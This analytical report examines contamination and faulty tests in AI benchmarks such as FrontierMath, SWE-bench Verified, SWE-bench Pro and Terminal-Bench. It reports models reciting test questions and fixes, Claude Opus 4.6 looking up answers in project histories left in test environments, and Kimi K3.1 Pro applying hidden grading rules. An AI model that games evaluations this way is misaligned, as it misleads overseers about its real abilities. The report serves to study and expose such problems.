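| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 (March 2026) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 | 8 |

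On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. Epoch correctly wrote that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" by GPT-5.2 Pro, but the scores are also poor evidence against over-fitting, because the held-out problems may be easier. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, an exact test for small samples gives about a 3% chance of a difference at least as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, and about 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Combining the three results doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the models took the same 48 problems.

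If the held-out problems are 40 points easier, a gap of −30 would mean that contamination had added 10 points to the score on the seen problems. The table does not rule this out. Epoch also found many faulty problems a few months later. If the faulty problems made up a larger share of the 28 seen problems than of the held-out ones, that could have produced the negative gaps.

Other companies' models would be a useful control. OpenAI has exclusive access to the 28 problems, so a Claude or Gemini model should have no advantage on them. If such a model also scored 30 points higher on the holdout, the difference would come from the problems themselves, and an OpenAI model with a much smaller difference in favour of the holdout would then be suspicious.

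The 10-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction contamination would produce, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +25 points, and Epoch does not consider it significant. With only 53 held-out problems, a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about trends. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the Tier 4 score rose by 7 points on the seen problems and 5 points on the holdout, a difference of less than one problem. With so few problems, these similar rises don't rule out that contamination added a few points.

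After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. Memorising the original answer would not have been enough to solve the harder version.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from finding related work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch allows such searches because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look things up too, but the problem then tests something different from what its author intended.

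### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious assumption. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the problems, Epoch released a second version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

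For a year and a half, one of the best-known tests of mathematical ability had faults in a large share of its questions, and outsiders could not have found them because they couldn't read the questions. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, since few people can check research-level mathematics even when it is public, and one of the published example problems also had an error until January 2026. But users of a public benchmark can at least compare a model's solution with the official one and report a suspected error.

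These errors mostly pushed scores down. If correct answers are marked wrong on a third of the problems, a perfect model scores about 67%, and a true rise of 30 points appears as 20, which understates the trend instead of inflating it. Before the correction, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3, which may have been much closer to the highest achievable score than readers thought.

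The errors also cast doubt on a forecast by Epoch. In October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and Epoch guessed that repeated attempts by the same models would never raise that figure above 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were too hard for these models. Many of those problems may instead have been faulty.

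Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the order of the models broadly the same. This is mildly reassuring about contamination. If OpenAI's models had memorised the old solutions, they would have received credit for wrong answers and lost those points after the correction, while their rivals gained. A direct check would be to see whether OpenAI's models gave the old key's wrong answers on problems that OpenAI had seen.

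### Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6%

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. It rose to 13% in October with GPT-5 Pro, 31% in January 2026 with GPT-5.2 Pro and 38% in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%) in the corrected version.

The correction explains only part of the last step. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original 48 problems. Epoch removed 7 problems from the tier and corrected 12. If all 18 solved problems had stayed in the set unchanged and the model had solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 30 of 41, or 73%. Even on these generous assumptions, the best score rose by another 24 points between March and September.

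Differences in testing also make the scores harder to compare over time. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software had technical problems. GPT-5 Pro had web search in one of its two runs but scored 13% in both. In November 2025, Epoch let models use ten times as many tokens. In an earlier test of this change on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29%. These effects are small next to a rise of more than 90 points.

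A competitor's scores give the best indication of how much OpenAI's access could matter. Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's table of results, lists 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the corrected Tier 4. Anthropic did not receive the problems from Epoch for development, though its servers have processed them during tests. Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems, four fewer than Astra. If OpenAI's access explained that entire difference, it would account for about 10 of the roughly 93 points the best score has gained since July 2025.

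## SWE-bench: public repositories and private code

SWE-bench, the best-known test of models' software engineering ability, uses problems that programmers had already solved in public, whereas Epoch AI built FrontierMath from problems that nobody had published.

### How a past bug fix becomes a test

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, usually on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a bug opens an issue to describe it. A programmer then proposes a fix in a pull request, which usually includes new automatic tests. If the project's maintainers accept it, the fix and its tests become part of the code.

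SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks, each based on a fix for a reported issue in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), 850 tasks come from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra library SymPy, together over half the benchmark.

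The issue, the discussion, the fix and the hidden tests were therefore on GitHub before SWE-bench existed. The fix also stays in later versions of the project unless someone rewrites that code. A developer that removes only SWE-bench's own files from its training data leaves most of this material in. To be safe, it would also have to remove projects such as Django, which would make its model worse at web programming.

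Some of the tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on this set with almost every major model release.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models had memorized these tasks. The test gave each model only the project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, the abstract gives a maximum of 53%, but the paper's chart shows two models at 55% and 56%.

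Some issues mention the file, so the researchers also reported results that exclude those issues. The table shows these results for an older and a newer model from each company.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 51% | 35% | 38% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 70% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 50% | 31% | 32% |
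| Claude 4 Opus (May 2025) | 66% | 47% | 42% |

A programmer who knows Django well could often name the right file too, so 70% doesn't prove that o3 remembered the individual issues. The newer issues are a better comparison because they come from the same projects and most of them date from after the SWE-bench tasks were collected. The four models scored 16 to 20 points lower on these issues, with a standard error of just under 5 points.

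The clearer issues in Verified explain little of the drop. The ten models averaged 57% on a random sample of SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, compared with 59% on Verified. The newer bugs may still be in less obvious places, which would account for some of the drop.

The gap between Verified and the newer issues hardly changed between older and newer models. It rose from 16 to 20 points for OpenAI and stayed at 19 for Anthropic. By this measure, models got better at naming files without relying more on memory.

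A second experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the real one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overlap was 15% on Verified and 10% on newer issues. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 35% and 18%, so the gap grew from 5 percentage points to 17.

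Much of a deleted function is old code that the fix didn't change, and a model can memorise that code without memorising the fix. The researchers therefore also compared the models' versions with the function as it was before the fix. On Verified, the Claude models' versions were a few points closer to the fixed function than to the buggy one. On newer issues, most models' versions were closer to the buggy one, even though the models were again given a description of the bug. This is decent evidence that some models had memorised fixes.

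In a third test, models saw only the code just before a changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 12% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 32%. OpenAI's chat models stayed at 17 to 18% over about a year. But 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, which a good programmer might guess. The test also had no newer issues for comparison.

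Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with human judges in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its replies contained details they had not yet given it. Each model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks, though these included correct file and function names, which are easier to guess. For more than 18% of the tasks, each model recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests. Disguising the repositories also lowered scores on Verified by 6 to 14 points but did not lower scores on newer tasks.

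### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and the version of Django that introduced it.

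OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to get each model to recite them, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models recited parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini reproduced the fix to Django's rule for valid usernames when given only the task's ID.

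This shows that the models had trained on at least some of the solutions. OpenAI published examples but no count of such cases or estimate of the points gained, so we don't know how much this training raised the models' scores. OpenAI's claim that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training is plausible, but the examples alone can't establish it.

The evidence on faulty tests is more thorough. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

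- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the issue never mentioned.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now also labeled "Flawed".

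### Tests that only a remembered fix can pass

Faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. One task is to make a tool in the Pylint project read Python's type hints. The original programmer happened to put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import a function with that name. A model that solves the problem well but gives its function a different name fails, while one that remembers the original fix will use the right name and pass.

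Suppose that a share f of the tasks reject every solution except close copies of the original, that a model can solve a share a of the other tasks by itself, and that it remembers a share m of all the fixes. If it always passes when it remembers the fix, then

score = (1 − f)·(a + m·(1 − a)) + f·m

The gain from memory on the sound tasks shrinks to zero as a approaches 1, because the model can solve them anyway, but the gain on the faulty tasks stays at f·m. With f at 16.4%, a model that could solve every sound task would score 83.6% with no memory of the fixes and 91.8% if it remembered half of them.

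Scores have passed that limit. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its audit. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, now lists developers' own results of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. A model that scores 95% fails 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty.

Memory is an obvious explanation, but not the only one. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some can be solved without remembering the answer, and a strong model may guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. Still, the last 10 or 15 points on this benchmark are a poor measure of programming ability.

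### SWE-bench Pro's three sets

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI had released it in September 2025 with longer tasks, whose original fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Are the tasks posted? | Is the code online? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
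| Held-out | 858 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | No | No |

The public and held-out tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. The licences are a legal deterrent at most, because web crawlers can still read the code. However, when OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found less evidence of memorisation, and no model recited a complete fix.

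Scale AI bought the commercial code from startups. Its tasks are semi-private, like ARC-AGI's, because Scale AI has tested commercial models on them.

Each task in the benchmark also includes a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. These additions are intended to make the tests fair. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Scores therefore depend heavily on knowing what the tests expect, and a model that remembers the original fix already has that information.

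### Scores on the public and commercial sets

Scale AI has tested several models on the public and commercial sets but has published no scores on the held-out set. The 2025 scores in the table come from Deng and colleagues. The 2026 public scores come from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the 2026 commercial scores come from Morph's copy of Scale AI's separate commercial leaderboard.

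| Model | Year | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | +10.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | +4.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | +8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | +3.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | +1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
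| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | +10.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | +15.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | +10.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | +4.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

For 2025, the table uses public scores from runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task, because Scale AI compares such scores with the commercial ones. Without those limits, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public set instead of 17.6%. Morph lists the 42.7% next to the 9.1% on commercial code, which makes the gap look like 34 points, but most of that gap probably comes from the larger budget.

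Every model did worse on the commercial code than on the public set, but scores rose almost as much on the commercial code. From 2025 to 2026, the best public score in the table rose by 36 points and the best commercial score by 34. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6, both scores rose by 29 points. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the public score rose by 33 points and the commercial score by 28. The gap between OpenAI's public and commercial scores widened by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the change could be due to chance. In log-odds, the average gap across models was no larger in 2026 than in 2025.

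This is good evidence that most of the rise on the public set did not come from memorised open-source fixes. It is weaker evidence of how fast the models themselves improved, because Scale AI ran the 2026 models with a different harness, mini-swe-agent, and larger budgets. These changes probably raised scores on both sets.

The new harness also had a security flaw. According to Morph, a user reported in March 2026 that the test environments contained each project's full history, including the fix. In a trial on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the answer in 21% of them. The maintainers fixed the flaw within a week, but Scale AI hasn't said which version produced its scores. If the commercial environments also contained later history, models could have found the answers there even though the code was private. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI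 coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from project histories.

### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the best-known figure for progress on SWE-bench Pro, a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium effort under Scale AI's limits. The 80.3% score is well above any score on Scale AI's leaderboard, so it presumably comes from a developer's own harness.

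Much of the 57-point rise may therefore have little to do with better models. Removing the limits raised GPT-5's score at high effort from 25.9% to 41.8%. Morph reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on OpenAI's harness and 41.0% on Scale AI's. If other models gained about as much from removing the limits and from switching harnesses, the two changes together would account for around 30 of the 57 points.

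The models at the top of the public range, Claude Fable 5 (80.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (89.9%), have no scores on Scale AI's commercial leaderboard. Their developer reported both public scores. The latest evidence from private code is the rise to 51.5% on the commercial leaderboard, and nobody outside the companies knows whether progress has continued at the same pace.

### Is the commercial code simply harder?

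Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of business software, while Scale Labs presents them as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Both could be true. The 2025 models in the table came out before Scale AI posted the benchmark, so they can't have trained on its task descriptions. The gaps between their public and commercial scores must come from some mix of harder code, familiarity with the open-source projects and chance.

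The standard errors may understate the role of chance, because tasks from the same repository resemble each other. Success rates on the public set ranged from below 10% in some repositories to above 50% in others. If the rates for whole repositories have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 11 repositories will typically differ from that of 18 others by about 6 points by chance, so a gap of 5 or 10 points would be unremarkable.

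Harder code would lower every model's score, but it would be less likely to change their order. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on the public set and lost to it by 4 on the commercial one. That 11-point swing is a little over two standard errors. It might mean that GPT-5.4 had trained more on the public projects, or that Claude Opus 4.6 is better at the kind of software startups write.

The held-out set would help settle this. It contains the same kind of code as the public set, so a model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have benefited from their publication. Scale AI built it for this check but says it won't put the results on its public leaderboards. The comparison still wouldn't detect contamination from the projects themselves, because the held-out fixes are online too.

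### About 30% of the public tasks are broken

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after auditing the public set. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the public set), while teams of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

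The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests raise them by accepting incomplete fixes. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, and the agents in 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks have tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out something the tests require, or instructions that mislead the model. By either count, these tasks make up roughly a quarter of the set, so a perfect programmer with no knowledge of the original fixes might score only about 75%.

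Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9% is far above that. It failed about 74 tasks, so it must have passed around 100 of the tasks that seem to penalise correct work. As on SWE-bench Verified, it may have memorised the fixes, looked them up or guessed what the tests required. Some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought.

OpenAI did not audit the commercial set, but Scale AI built it in much the same way as the public set, so it may have similar faults. If so, these could produce a gap in scores between the two sets, because a model may have memorized what an open-source project's tests require but can't have learned this about a startup's unpublished code. According to Morph, Scale AI released a second version in September 2026 with 642 checked public tasks. Scores on this version won't be directly comparable with earlier ones.

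## Models of 2026 that recite test questions and hidden grading rules

The SWE-bench fixes that models recited had been on GitHub for years, so a developer could have trained on them without using the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct contamination. Some models released in 2026 write out long runs of test questions with their answers, and one agent cites grading rules that nobody gave it. There is strong evidence that this happens, but much weaker evidence that it is accelerating, because that claim rests on a single pair of models.

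### What each kind of evidence can show

The most obvious check is to search the training data for test questions, but few developers publish that data, so outsiders usually have to look for traces of the questions in a model's output.

Some benchmark authors make this easier by including a marker, a long random string that nobody could guess. *The benchmark leak* (2026), a personal blog post on tianpan.co, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an unreleased base version of GPT-4 both reproduced the marker of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Both models must have trained on text that contained the marker, but that text could have been a discussion of the marker rather than the test questions. A model could also train on a copy of the questions without the marker, and then it would have no marker to reproduce.

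Evaluators can also measure a model's loss on the test questions, much as the Scale AI team did for GSM8K. GAIR-NLP, a research group that also took part in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used this kind of measure in an earlier project. But models also have low loss on simple or formulaic text, so a low loss is weak evidence that a model has seen the questions unless it is compared with the loss on equally predictable text.

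A model that has memorised a multiple-choice question should give the published order of its options an unusually high probability. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) tests for this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to all 24 possible orders of four options. If a model hasn't seen the questions, the published order would be the most probable for about 4% of them by chance, so a much higher share across a benchmark suggests a leak. Options in a natural order, such as ascending numbers, can cause false positives because a model would also give that order a higher probability without having seen the question.

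Another test gives the model half of a question and asks for the rest, but the model may be able to infer the second half from the first. Recitation avoids this problem because the input contains no part of the question. A model is very unlikely to produce a full question, four options and the right answer word for word by chance.

As early as March 2025, Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* described claims that models from six companies could reproduce questions from GSM8K and MMLU.

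None of these tests can show that a model is free of contamination. The leak experiments suggest that seeing test questions can raise a model's score even when it has seen them too rarely to recite them.

### Letting base models keep writing

Qin and colleagues tested base models, which have finished pre-training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. Researchers usually show such a model a few solved questions and then an unsolved one. The model writes an answer and, if nothing stops it, goes on to write another question in the same format. Evaluation software normally cuts off this extra text, but Qin and colleagues let it run for 256 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and compared the text with the rest of the test set. They did not ask the models for test questions, whereas OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used another model to elicit the answers.

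The researchers count a match only when a single generated item contains the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. On HumanEval, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution in full, so a different program that works is not a match. The researchers ignore any question that was already in the prompt.

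They ran the test on 20 benchmarks with four public base models from DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3), Xiaomi (MiMo) and Baidu (ERNIE). The table shows the share of the test set that the models recited for seven of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
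| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

After answering one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched the test set completely, in the same order. People who quote a test question in a forum don't usually quote the questions that follow it, so ERNIE's training data almost certainly included the test file or a copy of it. On HumanEval, ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced a task description, including the typo "examble".

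Baidu may have collected the file by accident, since copies of benchmark files are common in code repositories and poor filters can miss them. But models tend to forget stray copies, so recitation on this scale suggests that the file appeared many times or late in training.

The WinoGrande matches are a false alarm. As Qin and colleagues point out, that benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one twin can write the other. DROP may have a similar weakness, which they do not mention. It asks several questions about each passage, so a model with the passage in its prompt only has to think of another obvious question, such as how many field goals a team scored. The four models have similar match rates on DROP, as they do on WinoGrande.

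The percentages also can't show which benchmarks leaked most, because the models had more room to recite on some than on others. They had four attempts per problem on HumanEval, with 1,024 tokens for each, but only one attempt with 256 tokens on MMLU.

### Marking every recited question wrong

To see how much these leaks matter, Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's ordinary score, counting every recited question as wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The last column of the table below gives a milder correction, calculated from their figures, that excludes the recited questions from the total.

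| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Average without recited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | about 78 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | about 80 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | about 80 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the Anti-Hack score. In the heading for this result, the researchers claim that ERNIE's lead disappears once they remove the leaked examples. But if they had actually removed those examples, ERNIE would still have led by about 4 points.

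ERNIE's results on single benchmarks explain the difference:

| Benchmark | ERNIE, original | ERNIE, Anti-Hack | ERNIE, questions it didn't recite | DeepSeek, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% | 84.2% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 50.9% |

OpenBookQA is easy for current models. DeepSeek recited none of it and still got 95.8%, so ERNIE could surely have answered most of the recited questions without having seen them. A score of 14.2% is almost useless for judging its knowledge of science. The leak seems to have helped a lot more on GPQA, where ERNIE got 76% of the recited questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored about 50% on the whole benchmark.

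On these figures, contamination added about 9 points to ERNIE's GPQA score, 5 to its GSM8K score and 1 to its OpenBookQA score. These estimates could be too low, since the questions ERNIE didn't recite were probably in the same files. They could also be too high if the recited questions are easier to answer, perhaps because short questions are easier to recite. Other models' scores on the recited questions would help show whether they are easier.

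The Anti-Hack score can be wrong in both directions. Let R be the share of questions that a model recites, s the share of those that it could have solved without the leak, and e the amount that undetected leaks add to its score on the other questions. Then

ability − Anti-Hack score = R·s − (1 − R)·e

If a model recites many easy questions, the first term dominates and the Anti-Hack score is far too low. If it recites almost nothing but has trained on reworded questions, the second term dominates and the score is too high. The researchers call their measure conservative, but it can overstate a model's ability.

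The Anti-Hack score also depends heavily on the choice of reference answer. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more tests and different reference solutions. ERNIE recited nearly all the problem descriptions in both, but it recited the reference solutions for 96.3% of HumanEval problems and only 6.1% of HumanEval+ problems. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 3.7% on HumanEval and 78.7% on HumanEval+, and neither is a sensible estimate of how well it programs.

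The correction also slightly lowers the scores of clean models. More than a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose come from WinoGrande matches, which the researchers say are not evidence of leakage.

ERNIE's average score is 1.7 points above the next-best model's on the six benchmarks where no model recited more than 0.3% of the questions, compared with 5.2 points across all 20. The 1.7-point gap is a rough estimate of its real lead. ERNIE may well be the strongest of the four models, but by much less than its published benchmark scores suggest.

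### Grading rules that nobody gave the agent

An agent can also benefit from knowing how the grader works. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks on a computer's command line and checks the results with hidden tests. Its developers say version 4.0 fixed faulty tasks, adjusted time and memory limits, and removed tasks that had become too easy. Many of the remaining tasks presumably come from earlier versions, so model developers could have already seen them.

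In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published a report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched the previous month. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. The previous model, Kimi K3, never did so. The report has not gone through peer review, but Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. They counted the tasks on which each model stated a hidden rule:

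| Setting | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 1 of 63 (1.6%) | 9 of 63 (14.3%) |
| When listing its instructions | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 34 of 66 (51.5%) |

For the first row, the researchers made sure that the rule had not appeared in the task or in the agent's tool outputs. For the second, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves so that the model would continue by listing its instructions.

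One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices, although the task mentions no ranges. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so this is not the most convincing example. In another task, about radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction that it had a physical reason to make, but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The task contains no such instruction, and the model's answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

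A language model acting as an automatic judge produced these counts. The researchers call its findings "candidates" and don't report how often people agreed with it. The judge could count a good guess as recall, since a skilled engineer can often predict what a test will check.

The judge flagged only one of Kimi K3's 63 ordinary attempts, so it doesn't raise false alarms all the time. If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a difference as large as nine against one would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference when listing instructions is far too large to be luck. But K3.1 Pro is a stronger model and may simply guess requirements better. It would help to have people compare a sample of its statements with the tests, without knowing which model wrote them.

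Schaeffer and Räuker also edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, but K3.1 Pro kept applying the rule. This is better evidence than the counts because a model that guessed the requirements from the task would have followed the edited files.

The model may have trained on the test files, but it might instead have seen other agents' published attempts, including the test results, or have been trained on the same tasks with the tests as its reward. Trial and error could teach a model that a certain format passes, but it would be an unlikely way to learn four exact vocal ranges.

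### Small changes to familiar tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo tested familiarity another way in MaxxBench, which the company Unlap published in October 2026. They changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. An agent that solves each task from its description should handle such a change, but one that reproduces a familiar solution may fail.

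Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

Each drop has a standard error between 4 and 7 points, depending on how often repeated attempts at the same task agree. Both drops are probably real, but the difference between them could easily be noise.

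Memorised solutions are one possible explanation. According to its launch text, *DeepSWE* uses tasks written from scratch, so no earlier model could have picked up the solutions from a project's history. Both of these models came out after the tasks were published, so that protection doesn't cover them. Another possible explanation is that the altered tasks are harder for every model. An extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail, and an unusual one goes against habits it learned from ordinary code.

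Neither the size of a score drop nor a difference in drops between models is enough to tell whether the cause is familiarity with the old questions or the difficulty of the new ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an older set of programming tasks with deliberately harder ones, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. All six models in its comparison scored lower, but Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points while Gemini 4 Argon lost 21. Familiarity with the older tasks might explain some of that variation, but harder tasks alone can also lower some models' scores much more than others'.

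The best control would be a model finished before DeepSWE appeared, such as GPT-5.4, which scored 56% on DeepSWE's launch leaderboard. If GPT-5.4 also dropped by about 14 points on the altered tasks, that would suggest the altered tasks are simply harder. If its score stayed the same, the newer models' drops would be good evidence of overfitting. Without such a control, the two drops show that the models adapt imperfectly, but not why.

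### Two Kimi models and the trend

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro make an unusually good comparison. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), they share a base model and differ mainly in their later training, which included much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro recalls rules that K3 does not, it probably learned them in that later training.

The public score rose steeply at the same time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score went from 13% to 67% in about three months. It is unclear how much of that rise, if any, is trend inflation.

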